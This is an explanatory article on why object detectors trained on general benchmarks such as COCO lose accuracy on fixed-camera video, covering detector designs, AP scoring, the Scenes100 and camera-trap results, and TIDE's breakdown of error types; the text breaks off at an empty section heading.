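# Domain shift when object detectors trained on general benchmarks are applied to fixed-camera video

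## What does an object detector do, and what is different about a fixed camera?

An object detector is a program that tries to find every object of certain kinds in an image, draw a rectangle around each one, and name its kind. Traffic counters, security cameras and driver-assistance systems depend on object detectors. Today's detectors are neural networks, usually trained and scored on a general benchmark, which is a large labelled collection of varied photographs, most often COCO. Many are then used with fixed cameras, whose position, direction and lens do not change, so the background stays in place for months. Detectors are often less accurate there than on the benchmark, and because the view hardly changes, the same mistakes can recur frame after frame.

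### From pixels to candidates

The first part of a detector, its backbone, converts the image into features. These form a coarse grid over the image, and each cell holds hundreds of numbers that describe the patch around it. A convolutional network computes these numbers by sliding small filters across the image, using the same filters at every position. It does this in many layers, and deeper layers take in larger patches. Transformers, a newer design, combine information from all patches at once through attention. Both designs learn what objects look like from examples instead of hand-written rules. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its boxes match boxes that people drew reasonably well.

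From the features the detector derives candidates, boxes that it holds internally and mostly discards. How it gets them depends on the family.

Ren, He and colleagues (2015) described the classic two-stage method in *Faster R-CNN*. The network computes features on a grid with cells 16 pixels apart, so an image of 1000 by 600 pixels has about 60 by 40 positions. At each position the network places nine reference boxes, called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes, which makes roughly 20,000 anchors per image. For each anchor, it computes a score for whether the box contains an object or only background, and four corrections that move the box's centre and adjust its width and height. The corrected boxes are called region proposals. The network removes near-duplicates, which leaves about 2,000 proposals, and passes the 300 with the highest scores to a second stage. This stage uses the features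 inside each proposal to compute a score for every category and correct the box again.

The YOLO family skips the proposal stage. The original version, introduced in *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid, and the cell that contains an object's centre is responsible for detecting that object. Each cell predicts two boxes, so there are 98 candidates per image. Each box has a confidence value, trained to approximate the probability that the box contains an object multiplied by how well the box fits it. The network multiplies this value by the cell's category probabilities to get the final score. A low score can therefore reflect uncertainty about what the object is or where its edges are.

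Current versions keep the grid but make it much finer. The 2026 release, YOLO26, outputs 8,400 candidates (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026, *Ultralytics YOLO26*), which is the total number of cells in grids of 80 by 80, 40 by 40 and 20 by 20. The finest grid is used for small objects and the coarsest for large ones.

A third design does without anchors. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) presented DETR, which starts from 100 "object queries", each a list of learned numbers that works as an empty slot. Each slot uses attention to gather information from the whole image and from the other slots, then produces either a box with a category or a "no object" answer. *NMS Strikes Back* (2022) points out that the original DETR uses the same queries for every image, while many later versions derive them from the image. *Self-Supervised Fixed-Scene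 Adaptation for Object-Detection in Real-Time Surveillance* (Justad, 2026) explains that RF-DETR, a recent example, picks the places in the feature grid most likely to hold objects and starts its queries there, which makes them more like region proposals than DETR's fixed slots are.

### Duplicates and the threshold

A detector usually produces several high-scoring boxes around one car because of how it is trained. Faster R-CNN counts every anchor that overlaps an object closely enough as correct, and YOLO26's 8,400-candidate output is trained on up to ten grid positions per object. The duplicate boxes then have to be removed.

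The usual remedy is non-maximum suppression. The program keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box of the same category that overlaps it by more than a set amount, then repeats with the highest-scoring box still left. This works well for cars on an open road, but in a crowd it can delete a correct box, because the boxes around two people standing close together may overlap as much as two boxes around one person.

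DETR avoids non-maximum suppression by training differently. For each training image, an algorithm pairs every labelled object with exactly one slot, and the remaining slots should output "no object". A second box on the same car therefore counts as an error during training, and attention between the slots lets the network suppress it. Carion and colleagues checked this by adding non-maximum suppression after each decoder layer. It improved results at the first layer, where the slots have not yet exchanged enough information, but slightly worsened them at the last layers by removing correct boxes.

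YOLO has since moved in the same direction. By default, YOLO26 uses an output trained with one position per object, which gives at most 300 boxes and needs no suppression step. The 8,400-candidate output is still available and is typically a little more accurate, but it needs suppression. Jocher and colleagues report that some hardware cannot run an operation the default output relies on, and the export software then switches to the other output, so a camera running YOLO26 may be using either one.

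| Step | Faster R-CNN | YOLO | DETR type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | about 20,000 anchors, cut to 300 proposals | boxes at grid cells: 98 in 2015, 8,400 in YOLO26's dense output | a fixed number of queries, 100 in the original |
| Category scores | in a second stage, per proposal | in the same pass as the boxes | in the same pass, with "no object" as an extra category |
| Duplicates | suppression step | suppression step; none in YOLO26's default output | one-to-one training and attention between queries |

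Each remaining box has a confidence score from 0 to 1, and the detector discards boxes that score below a threshold chosen by whoever installs it. No single threshold suits every camera. Lowering the threshold produces more false positives (boxes that match no labelled object), and raising it produces more missed objects.

### How accuracy is measured

The standard measure of how well a predicted box fits an object is intersection over union (IoU), the area the predicted box shares with the labeled box divided by the area the two cover together. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. The same error in pixels lowers IoU more for small objects than for large ones. If a box is the right size but 10 pixels too far to the right, its IoU is 90/110, or 0.82, for an object 100 pixels wide, but only 10/30, or 0.33, for an object 20 pixels wide. A correct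 box is commonly required to have an IoU of at least 0.5, so the smaller object would count as missed and its box as a false positive.

Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector found. A second box on an object already found counts as a false positive.

Precision and recall both depend on the threshold, so benchmarks use average precision (AP), which summarises precision over all levels of recall. For example, a detector might report five boxes for an image with four labelled objects. Ranked from highest to lowest score, the boxes are right, right, wrong, right, wrong.

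| Rank | Box | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 1/1 = 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | right | 2/2 = 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | wrong | 2/3 = 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | right | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | wrong | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.75 |

Precision is 1, 1 and 0.75 at the three correct boxes. The usual "interpolated" AP gives each recall level the highest precision reached at that level or any higher one. This interpolated precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75, and 0 beyond that because the detector never found the fourth object. The AP is the area under this curve, which is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.6875.

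The fifth box is wrong but does not lower AP, and neither would a hundred more wrong boxes ranked below it. If the mistake at rank 3 had come first, AP would have dropped to 0.5625. AP is higher when correct boxes rank above wrong ones, so a detector with a respectable AP can still produce many false positives when the threshold is set low.

Published AP figures are averages over the object categories, which many papers call mAP. AP50 counts a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. Plain AP averages the results at ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so it also penalises loosely fitting boxes. On COCO, the original DETR reached an AP50 of 62.4 and an AP of 42.0 out of 100. The YOLO26 models range from 40.9 to 57.5 AP, depending on their size, and Justad lists the largest RF-DETR at 60.1 AP, with an AP50 of 78.5.

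### COCO

These scores measure performance on one kind of picture. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) describes a dataset of 328,000 images, mostly from Flickr, a website where amateur photographers upload their work. Paid annotators marked 2.5 million objects in them. The original plan had 91 categories, including people, dogs, chairs and cars, but detectors today train on 80. The 2017 edition, which Carion and colleagues used, has 118,000 training images and 5,000 validation images.

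To find busier scenes for COCO, Lin and colleagues searched for pairs such as "dog + car", because a search for "dog" alone returns large, centred dogs. COCO images contain 7.7 labelled objects on average, against 2.3 in PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark. But the people who took these photos still chose a subject and a moment, and usually aimed at something. *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets* (2021) mapped object positions in COCO and found them mostly near the middle and seldom at the edges. *Corner Cases* (2025), a study of the image collection ImageNet, attributes the clustering of objects around the centre of its images to photographers' habit of aiming at a subject.

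Trained detectors reflect the object sizes common in their training images. When Carion and colleagues plotted the boxes that individual DETR queries produce, almost every query tended to output boxes spanning the whole image, which are common in COCO. Such boxes are of little use for detecting objects in video from a camera on a lamp post.

### Domain shift

Such a mismatch is called domain shift, which is a difference between the data a detector learned from (the source) and the data people use it on (the target). *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026), a survey of the subject, defines it in terms of probability. Let x be an image and y its correct boxes and categories. The source has a distribution P_S(x, y) over such pairs, the target has a distribution P_T(x, y), and domain shift occurs whenever the two differ. Since P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), the difference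 can lie in which images occur, which labels belong to a given image, or both.

For fixed cameras it helps to separate four differences that the survey also distinguishes.

- **Appearance.** At night a camera may switch to infrared and deliver a grey, grainy picture. A person in it is still a person, so P(y | x) stays the same while P(x) changes. The technical term is covariate shift.
- **Object frequency.** A camera above a junction records cars all day and practically never a toothbrush or a giraffe, both of which are COCO categories.
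- **Context.** Context means everything around an object that a detector may use to recognise it. A detector may have learned cars from street-level photographs with road and houses behind them. From a mast above a car park, the same cars appear as roofs in rows on asphalt.
- **What the labels mean.** COCO has separate categories for cars, buses and trucks. The owner of a traffic camera may want a single category, "vehicle", or may count a delivery van as a truck where COCO's annotators would have marked a car. The image is the same and the correct answer has changed.

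Deshmukh and colleagues add a fifth cause, features that no longer separate the categories well, but this is better seen as an effect of the changed data on the network. A newly installed camera usually introduces several of the other four causes at once, which makes it hard to say how much of the drop in AP is due to each.

The damage also travels through the detector. The survey expresses this by splitting the output into two steps, where b stands for the candidates:

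P_T(y | x) = ∫ P_T(y | b, x) · P_T(b | x) db

The second factor describes which candidates arise from the image, and the first describes what the later part of the network does with them. If no candidate covers a cyclist at the edge of the picture, improving only the later part will not make the detector find the cyclist. In an old experiment, Ren and colleagues changed only the candidates (proposals) given to a detector's second stage. The detector reached an AP of 55.1 on PASCAL VOC with the 100 highest-scoring proposals, but 44.6 with 100 random ones. With 1,000 random proposals, AP recovered to 55.8, so the loss came from objects that no proposal covered.

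It is less clear how far this applies to newer designs. Deshmukh and colleagues also treat grid positions and queries as candidates, though implicit ones. But a YOLO grid has a cell at every location whatever the image contains, so an object that YOLO misses more likely had a candidate whose score was too low, and changing the scoring could recover it.

### What is special about a fixed camera

*Towards Automatic Model Specialization for Edge Video Analytics* (Rivas, Guim and colleagues, 2021) defines a static camera as one that keeps its position and orientation, so that it shows the same scene through the same lens from the same distance. The mounting height and focal length therefore fix the angle and size at which objects appear at each spot in the image, while the surroundings determine which objects appear at all. A general benchmark deliberately varies all of these so that a network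 learns to recognise a dog, for example, from any side.

A network for a single junction does not need to distinguish cars from household objects such as toothbrushes. Rivas and colleagues argue that a much smaller network is therefore enough, if it is trained for that junction. A base detector trained on a general benchmark and used unchanged does not get this benefit.

The background repeats as well. Because it stays mostly still, a program can detect change by comparing frames pixel by pixel. Rivas and colleagues use this to find moving objects, assuming that whatever moves is of interest, though this misses objects such as parked cars. A still background also means that the same false positive can recur in every frame. If a dustbin beside the road scores 0.6 as a person and the threshold is 0.5, it produces one false positive among thousands of images in a benchmark. On a camera that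 delivers ten frames per second, the same dustbin can produce 36,000 false positives in an hour.

Successive frames from a fixed camera are nearly identical. Rivas and colleagues give 10 to 30 frames per second as standard for such cameras, so consecutive frames are at most 100 milliseconds apart, and in most places nothing new happens in that time. At the lower rate, a camera produces 864,000 frames a day, about seven times the number of training images in COCO, but with far less variety. Lin and colleagues kept near-repeats rare in COCO by taking at most five pictures by any one photographer from a short span of time, whereas fixed-camera footage consists almost entirely of near-repeats. Testing a detector on a thousand consecutive frames is therefore closer to testing it on one situation than on a thousand.

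Over longer periods the image does change, as shadows move across the road, lamps come on in the evening, trees lose their leaves, and snow covers the lane markings. Each of these changes can be a domain shift, with the same camera as source and target. Justad worked mainly with Scenes100, a collection of footage from 100 fixed cameras, but also trained detectors on a summer scene and ran them on a winter one. The performance of all these detectors fell relative to that of detectors that had never been adapted to the scene.

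## How much accuracy do general detectors lose on fixed cameras?

A detector trained on COCO scored 51.29 AP on COCO's validation images and 41.11 on Scenes100, the footage from 100 fixed cameras that Justad also used. Zhang and Hoai, who created Scenes100, report both figures in *Object Detection with Self-Supervised Scene Adaptation* (2023). Other detectors lost between 4.5 and 14 points on the same videos. It is hard to say how much of the loss comes from domain shift, because the two datasets also differ in how difficult their images are and how people labelled them.

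### Scenes100

Zhang and Hoai searched YouTube for live streams with keywords such as "street camera" and "live webcam". They recorded about 200 streams between September 2020 and February 2022 and kept 100. Each video comes from a fixed camera, lasts more than two hours and is at least 720 pixels wide and high. The cameras are spread over 16 countries and territories. Zhang and Hoai's *Supplementary Material for CVPR 2023 Paper* describes twelve of the scenes, including a clear view of Jackson, Wyoming, a shaded walkway in Osaka where people block one another from view, a room in Katashina with people behind desks and chairs, and a very dark scene in Wales with strong motion blur.

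The dataset has two categories, "person" and "vehicle". "Person" is the same as in COCO. "Vehicle" covers everything with four or more wheels, which Zhang and Hoai equate with COCO's car, bus and truck categories.

The first 90 minutes of each video are for training. The test frames are spaced evenly through the rest, and a company drew the boxes on them. Zhang and Hoai chose fewer frames for cameras with more objects in view, so that every video would have about 840 boxes. A camera with three cars in view needs 280 labelled frames, but one with 100 people needs only about eight, so the score for a crowded place depends on very few frames.

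Many of the cameras have wide-angle lenses and show objects too far away to label. Zhang and Hoai drew masks by hand over the parts of the image with these objects. Before scoring, they removed every labelled or predicted box with at least one corner inside a mask.

They then computed two versions of AP for each video and averaged each version over the 100 videos, so every camera counts equally. Plain AP gives both categories the same weight, while weighted AP weights each category by its number of labelled objects. At a camera with 800 cars and 40 pedestrians, pedestrians get half the weight in plain AP but only about 5 per cent in weighted AP.

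### The same detectors on both datasets

The base detectors were two versions of Faster R-CNN, one with a 50-layer backbone (ResNet-50) and one with a 101-layer backbone (ResNet-101). Zhang and Hoai took versions already trained on COCO and trained them further on COCO images with the labels reduced to person and vehicle, so both tests use the same two categories.

The ResNet-101 detector lost 10.18 points of AP, about a fifth of its score. Its AP50 also fell by about a fifth, from 77.46 to 63.10. The detector probably missed more objects or gave high scores to more false positives, because looser boxes alone should have lowered AP50, the more tolerant measure, much less than AP. This inference is weaker for very small objects, where an error of a few pixels is enough to fail the AP50 test too.

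The ResNet-50 detector's AP fell from 50.05 on COCO to 40.52 on the fixed cameras. The larger backbone raised AP by 1.24 points on COCO but by only 0.59 on the fixed cameras.

In *Efficiency-preserving Scene-adaptive Object Detection*, Zhang, Truong and Hoai (2024) added three detectors to the comparison: a Faster R-CNN with a smaller backbone, YOLOv8s (a small YOLO model) and DINO-5scale (a heavy DETR-type detector). They trained these on the same two-category version of COCO. The scores below are weighted, so the ResNet-101 figures differ slightly from those above.

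| Detector | AP on COCO | AP on Scenes100 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-5scale | 54.65 | 40.54 | 14.11 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 52.77 | 41.96 | 10.81 |
| YOLOv8s | 48.61 | 44.10 | 4.51 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-18 | 46.96 | 35.68 | 11.28 |

The four detectors rank differently on COCO and Scenes100. DINO-5scale falls from first on COCO to third on Scenes100, while YOLOv8s rises from third to first. Someone choosing among the four for a street camera by COCO score alone would pick DINO-5scale, which loses the most accuracy.

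Zhang and colleagues think object size is the likely reason. Objects in Scenes100 are considerably smaller than in COCO, and they think YOLOv8s handles small objects better. Some evidence supports the role of size. When they doubled the size of the frames, the base detectors became much more accurate, although enlarging a picture adds no detail. The explanation for YOLOv8s is less certain, and it does not extend to YOLO models in general.

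### RF-DETR and YOLO11 on the same videos

In 2026, Justad tested two newer detectors, RF-DETR and YOLO11, on Scenes100 in two sizes each. The table gives their scores without adaptation, from 0 to 100. The columns from "Person" onwards are plain AP. Small objects have boxes that cover less than 32 by 32 pixels in the original video, and large objects have boxes that cover at least 96 by 96.

| Detector | Weighted AP | Weighted AP50 | Person | Vehicle | Small | Medium | Large |
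|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RF-DETR Medium | 45.4 | 70.3 | 31.0 | 51.5 | 18.1 | 52.6 | 66.5 |
| YOLO11 Large | 42.3 | 61.8 | 28.6 | 46.5 | 13.8 | 49.4 | 64.0 |
| RF-DETR Nano | 41.1 | 68.0 | 26.9 | 48.5 | 15.5 | 47.7 | 62.7 |
| YOLO11 Nano | 24.1 | 41.1 | 15.4 | 27.6 | 4.3 | 26.3 | 46.7 |

Object size affects accuracy more here than the choice among the three stronger detectors. They score within four points of each other on large objects, but each scores 47 to 50 points lower on small objects than on large ones. YOLO11 Nano is nearly useless for small objects. All four detectors score 12 to 22 points higher on vehicles than on people. Size may explain part of this gap too, since a pedestrian covers fewer pixels than a car at the same distance.

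The size columns suggest that detectors will do much worse than the average on video from a camera far from the scene. The columns do not measure domain shift by themselves, since small objects are hard to detect on COCO too.

YOLO11 Large scores about one point higher than RF-DETR Nano in AP but six points lower in AP50, which suggests that RF-DETR Nano finds more objects but fits its boxes less tightly. The smaller RF-DETR Nano may therefore be the better choice for counting cars, where exact boxes hardly matter.

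Differences between these scores and the published COCO scores don't reliably show how much accuracy is lost, because COCO AP is averaged over 80 categories and Scenes100 AP over only two. RF-DETR Medium has 54.7 AP on COCO and a plain AP of 44.3 on Scenes100. The gap is close to the ten-point loss described earlier, but that may be a coincidence.

Comparing results between research groups is nearly as risky, even when the videos are identical. YOLO11 Large scores 42.3 in Justad's test. In Zhang and Hoai's test, the ResNet-101 Faster R-CNN, a design from 2015, scored 42.0, and YOLOv8s, an older and smaller relative of YOLO11 Large, scored 44.1. These scores can't reliably show whether detectors have improved on fixed cameras, because the set-ups differ in at least two ways.

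First, Justad used detectors with all 80 COCO categories and merged car, bus and truck into "vehicle" for scoring, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on the two categories. Merging can create false positives. If a detector labels a van as both a car and a truck, suppression within each category keeps both boxes, and after merging one of them is a duplicate.

Second, Justad shrank every frame to 640 by 640 pixels. YOLO11 keeps the proportions of the frame and pads the rest of the square, while RF-DETR stretches the frame to fill it. A pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 60 tall in a 1920 by 1080 video therefore reaches YOLO11 as roughly 7 by 20 pixels and RF-DETR as 7 by 36. Some of RF-DETR's lead on small objects could come from these extra pixels. Justad kept each model's resizing method because changing it caused a substantial drop in accuracy.

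All the models did badly in scenes with dense, small objects far from the camera. In scene 019 in New York City, an extremely wide view in which objects hide one another, YOLO11 Nano detected nothing, and the best configuration reached a weighted AP of only 22 even after adaptation to the scene. The scoring rule may also lower results in such scenes, because Justad followed COCO practice and counted only the 100 highest-scoring boxes per image. In a frame with 150 labelled people, even a perfect detector would be credited with at most two thirds of them.

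### What the ten-point gap contains

The COCO and Scenes100 scores come from different images, so the difference between them combines the effect of domain shift with any difference in how hard the images are. If a detector trained on many labelled frames from these same cameras also scored 42, the footage itself would be hard, and training data that matched it better would not help.

That does not seem to explain the whole loss. Zhang and colleagues later raised the ResNet-101 detector's score from 41.96 to 50.39 by adapting it, without human labels from the cameras and without enlarging the frames during use. Most of the missing accuracy could therefore be recovered from the same pictures. The gain still doesn't isolate the effect of the shift, because an adapted detector can also benefit from knowing the scene, an advantage that no detector has on COCO.

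Crowding probably lowers accuracy by making the scenes themselves harder. Some Scenes100 cameras show more than 50 objects at once, compared with an average of 7.7 per image in COCO. Zhang and Hoai compared the number of boxes people drew per frame with the number produced by their detectors and a tracking program together. The two counts were closely related up to about 50 objects per frame, but in denser scenes the programs produced too few boxes. The comparison is rough because the counts came from different parts of each video.

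Labels also differ between datasets. Scenes100 counts a golf cart as a vehicle because it has four wheels, but COCO has no category for it. How tightly annotators draw their boxes also matters, especially for small objects. If a labeller leaves a two-pixel margin around a 20-by-20-pixel object, the labelled box measures 24 by 24 pixels. A perfectly tight prediction then has an IoU of 400/576, or 0.69, and fails six of the ten thresholds that AP averages over. AP on such objects drops sharply even though the detector has made no mistake that a user would care about.

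The masks have the opposite effect. They exclude distant objects, which detectors would mostly have missed, along with any false positives in the same area. Excluding these objects is reasonable, since nobody can score a detector on objects that people cannot label. But for an operator who needs to detect objects across the whole frame, the loss is larger than ten points.

Scoring each camera separately also tends to make the result look better, for a less obvious reason. On COCO, the ranking of boxes behind AP runs across all the validation images, whereas on Scenes100 it runs only within one video. Imagine two cameras with two objects each:

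| | Correct boxes | Wrong box | AP alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera A | 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Camera B | 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |

Each camera has a perfect AP on its own because its wrong box ranks below its correct ones. When the boxes from both cameras are ranked together, camera A's wrong box comes before both of camera B's correct boxes, and AP falls to 0.9. An operator who sets one threshold for both cameras has the same problem, because a threshold of 0.55 removes all of camera B's boxes and a threshold of 0.3 keeps camera A's false positive.

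Nobody can add these effects up from the published figures. The ten-point loss fairly describes one detector's result under one scoring procedure, but it is a poor estimate of the loss caused by domain shift itself.

### Differences between cameras

The average also hides an enormous spread. Zhang and Hoai's supplement gives the weighted AP of the unadapted ResNet-101 detector for five single cameras.

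| Video | Weighted AP | What Zhang and Hoai observed |
|---|---|---|
| 154 | 17.59 | the detector misses cars in a complex scene with varied light and shadow |
| 007 | 25.13 | it misses many of the smaller objects |
| 051 | 32.84 | parked cars hide one another |
| 014 | 42.53 | it misses vehicles in the shade |
| 093 | 54.91 | snow covers the background and objects stand well apart |

The five cameras were chosen because adaptation worked unusually well or badly there, so they don't show how common such scores are. They do show that the average is a bad prediction for any one camera. The detector's weighted AP was 52.77 on COCO, slightly higher at camera 093, and a third of the COCO score at camera 154.

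A detector's score can also change at a single camera. Justad's seasonal test took summer frames from video 001, the view of Jackson, and used an image generator to redraw them with snow. All four unadapted detectors scored 12 to 15 points higher on the generated winter frames than on the originals. YOLO11 Large, for example, rose from 52.7 to 67.6. These differences, at one camera with an unchanged view, are larger than the average gap between COCO and Scenes100.

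Snow may not be the reason, because the generator also changed the contents of the scene. After Justad corrected the labels, there were 344 people instead of 485, and 229 vehicles instead of 221. People are harder to detect, so a smaller share of them raises weighted AP, but judging by RF-DETR Medium's average category scores, this accounts for only about two points. The people who disappeared may have been the hardest to see, or the generated images may have been cleaner than real video. Either way, the contents of the test scenes can change AP more than switching datasets does.

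On the original frames of this camera, YOLO11 Large also beat RF-DETR Medium, by 52.7 to 50.6, although YOLO11 Large is three points behind on average. An installer will learn more from testing both detectors on a few hundred labelled objects from the actual camera than from the averages.

### Wildlife cameras at known and new locations

Wildlife research avoids some of these problems. A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes pictures when heat or movement triggers it. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 such pictures from 20 randomly chosen locations in the American Southwest. They trained detectors on pictures from ten of these locations, then tested them on pictures taken on other days at the same ten and on pictures from nine locations not used in training. The region, the kinds of animals and the labelling procedure stayed the same, so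 the two tests differed mainly in location.

Beery and colleagues used Faster R-CNN detectors that were pretrained on COCO and then fine-tuned on camera-trap images. Their experiment therefore measures how much accuracy a detector loses at a new location when it has already been trained on images from this kind of camera. They used an IoU threshold of 0.5 to count a box as correct because the annotators' boxes varied in precision.

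| Scoring | Backbone | Known locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each picture by itself | ResNet-101 | 77.10 | 70.17 |
| Each picture by itself | Inception-ResNet | 77.57 | 71.37 |
| Most confident box in a sequence | ResNet-101 | 84.78 | 84.09 |
| Most confident box in a sequence | Inception-ResNet | 86.22 | 85.44 |

On single images, accuracy falls six to seven points at new locations, so training on the right kind of camera does not remove the problem by itself. The AP50 loss between COCO and Scenes100 is about twice as large, but the two experiments differ too much to compare directly.

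The gap almost closes when the detector is scored on sequences of pictures instead of single pictures. The cameras took up to five pictures about a second apart, and in the lower rows of the table a sequence counts as correct if its most confident box is right, so one clear view of the animal is enough. On a street camera, this should help with someone who walks out from behind a lamp post, but not with a parked car that stays half hidden.

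Despite these respectable scores, results can still be bad in practice. Beery and colleagues report a precision of 1 per cent at a recall of 95 per cent. To find 95 of every 100 animals, a user would have to accept about 99 false positives for each correct box.

Moving to new locations hurt species classification far more than detection. A separate network that classified whole pictures misclassified 19.06 per cent at known locations and 41.04 per cent at new ones. To test whether the unfamiliar background was to blame, Beery and colleagues also trained a network on pictures cropped to the animal. It made fewer errors, but its error rate still rose from 8.14 to 19.56 per cent. The mix of species probably didn't cause the rise, because it was similar in the two test sets. More training pictures from the same places helped little. Accuracy on cropped animals at new locations was 80.6 per cent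 with a quarter of the training pictures, 83.0 per cent with half and 83.4 per cent with all of them.

This suggests that merging categories helps limit the accuracy a detector loses on fixed cameras. Scenes100 has only two categories, person and vehicle. A system that must tell vans from trucks, or a bobcat from a domestic cat, may lose considerably more accuracy at a new location than the Scenes100 figures suggest.

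The known-location scores are somewhat higher than a detector would achieve in deployment. Beery and colleagues alternated training and test days because splitting the data at a single date had made the test harder, as vegetation and animals changed with the seasons. In deployment, the footage always comes after the training data.

The experiment dates from 2018, but *SatoyamaCT* (2026), a benchmark of night-time infrared camera-trap pictures from Japan, still describes the substantial drop in accuracy at unseen locations as a central challenge. It also notes that no single dataset had let researchers vary region, camera placement, type of image and lighting together, so it is hard to tell which of these causes the loss.

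Some newer tests leave out detection errors. *WildIng* (2026) covers animal recognition across regions, using pictures from the African savanna and the American Southwest. The African pictures are crops that a detector cut out with a confidence above 0.7, each from an image with a single animal. This excludes animals that the detector missed or found with less confidence. Scores on such crops measure how well a network identifies the animals a detector has found, so they don't include the loss of accuracy at a new camera from animals the detector misses.

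## Which kinds of errors do they make?

A drop of ten AP points can come from missed cars, dustbins reported as people, or poorly fitting boxes. These errors need different remedies. For example, raising the confidence threshold removes some false positives, but it cannot recover a car for which the detector never produced a usable candidate. In tests with progressively worse weather and light, recent detectors lose accuracy mainly by missing more objects. A search found no full breakdown of errors on fixed cameras, so the evidence for those cameras is indirect.

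### Six types of error

Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, divided detection errors into six types. Their program needs only the reported boxes and the human labels, so it works with any detector. It classifies each false positive by comparing its highest IoU with a labelled object against two thresholds, 0.5 and 0.1.

| Error | Rule | Fixed-camera example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | IoU of at least 0.5 with an object of another category | a van labelled "car" comes out as a truck |
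| Badly placed box | IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 with an object of the right category | the box covers only the visible third of a parked car |
| Both | IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 with an object of another category | a "truck" box sits on the front third of a bus |
| Duplicate | IoU of at least 0.5 with an object that a higher-scoring box already matches | one bus gets two boxes, on its front and rear two thirds |
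| Background | IoU of at most 0.1 with every object | a dustbin comes out as a person |
| Missed object | no box matches the object, and no error of the first two types explains why | a dump truck gets no box at all |

The dump truck example in the table comes from a published paper, and the other examples are illustrations. *Towards Edge-Based Idle State Detection in Construction Machinery Using Surveillance Cameras* (2025) describes a YOLOv8 detector trained to find construction machines. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 88 per cent, but it often mistook dump trucks for background. Adding training images that showed only background increased false detections, particularly of dump trucks.

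Duplicate detections can survive non-maximum suppression, as with the bus. Each of its two boxes has an IoU of 0.67 with the bus but only 0.33 with the other box, so a suppression threshold of 0.5 keeps both.

If a loose box lies on an object that the detector failed to find, this scheme records a badly placed box rather than a missed object. A shift of a few pixels can also change the error type for small objects, because their IoU falls fastest. If a box around a pedestrian 20 pixels wide has the right size but sits 17 pixels too far to the right, its IoU is 3/37, or 0.08. The program then records a background error and a missed object, though a viewer would say that the detector had roughly found the pedestrian.

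### What each type costs

A wrong box with a high score lowers AP more than one with a low score, so counting errors is not enough. The earlier example had five boxes, four labelled objects and an AP of 0.6875. In a modified version, the detector also reports a dustbin as a person, with a higher score than any other box.

| Rank | Box | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong (the dustbin) | 0/1 = 0 | 0 |
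| 2 | right | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | right | 2/3 = 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | wrong | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | right | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 6 | wrong | 3/6 = 0.50 | 0.75 |

The best precision is now 0.67 at a recall of 0.5 or more, and 0.60 at a recall of 0.75. AP is therefore 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.483. The detector still finds the same three objects, but a single dustbin has lowered its AP by about 0.2.

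TIDE puts a price on each type of error in a similar way. It corrects all errors of one type, recomputes AP and takes the difference:

ΔAP = AP after the correction − original AP

The program corrects wrong classes and moves badly placed boxes onto their objects. If either change would produce a duplicate, it deletes the lower-scoring box. It also deletes existing duplicates, background errors and boxes that have both the wrong class and a bad position, since nobody can tell which object those boxes were meant for. Missed objects are harder to correct because an added box would need an invented score, so the program removes them from the total instead.

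If all three wrong boxes in the example lie on background, deleting them raises AP from 0.483 to 0.75, a gain of 0.267. Removing the missed fourth object from the total instead raises AP to 0.644, a gain of 0.161. Correcting both types of error raises AP to 1, a gain of 0.517, although the separate gains add up to only 0.428. This is a known oddity of AP, where correcting two error types together usually gains more than the sum of correcting each alone.

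Older tools, including COCO's own, avoid the gap by correcting one error type after another and keeping the earlier corrections, but the order then affects the result. In the example, correcting background errors raises AP by 0.267 if it is done first and by 0.356 if it is done second. Bolya and colleagues found the same effect on COCO, where the older procedure made background errors look far more important than they were. Their program instead measures each correction from the original AP.

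Mask R-CNN, a close relative of Faster R-CNN, has an AP50 of 61.7 on COCO. Missed objects lowered its score by 7.0 points and badly placed boxes by 6.2. Background errors lowered it by 4.1, wrong classes by 3.3, boxes with both the wrong class and a bad position by 1.2, and duplicates by 0.2. These figures apply when a correct box needs an IoU of 0.5. At 0.9, one of the strict thresholds included in plain AP, badly placed boxes lowered the score by 55.1 points.

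*Empirical Upper Bound, Error Diagnosis and Invariance Analysis of Modern Object Detectors* (Borji, 2020), from the same year, found that classification errors mattered more than badly placed boxes and duplicates. Borji counts misses as classification errors, so the two results are closer than they seem. Borji also used an image classifier to label the contents of human-drawn boxes. Even with these boxes, AP on COCO reached only 78.2, so naming objects is a large part of the difficulty.

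Some apparent detector errors come from the labels. Bolya and colleagues examined Mask R-CNN's 100 most confident background errors on COCO and traced 50 of them to faulty or ambiguous labels, such as unmarked doughnuts or a mannequin that may or may not count as a person. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that the original labels omitted 13.1 per cent of the objects in a sample of 600 COCO images. On a fixed camera, an unlabelled parked car could produce the same apparent false positive in every test frame, so it is worth checking the most confident errors before retraining the detector to remove them.

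### Where the detector loses an object

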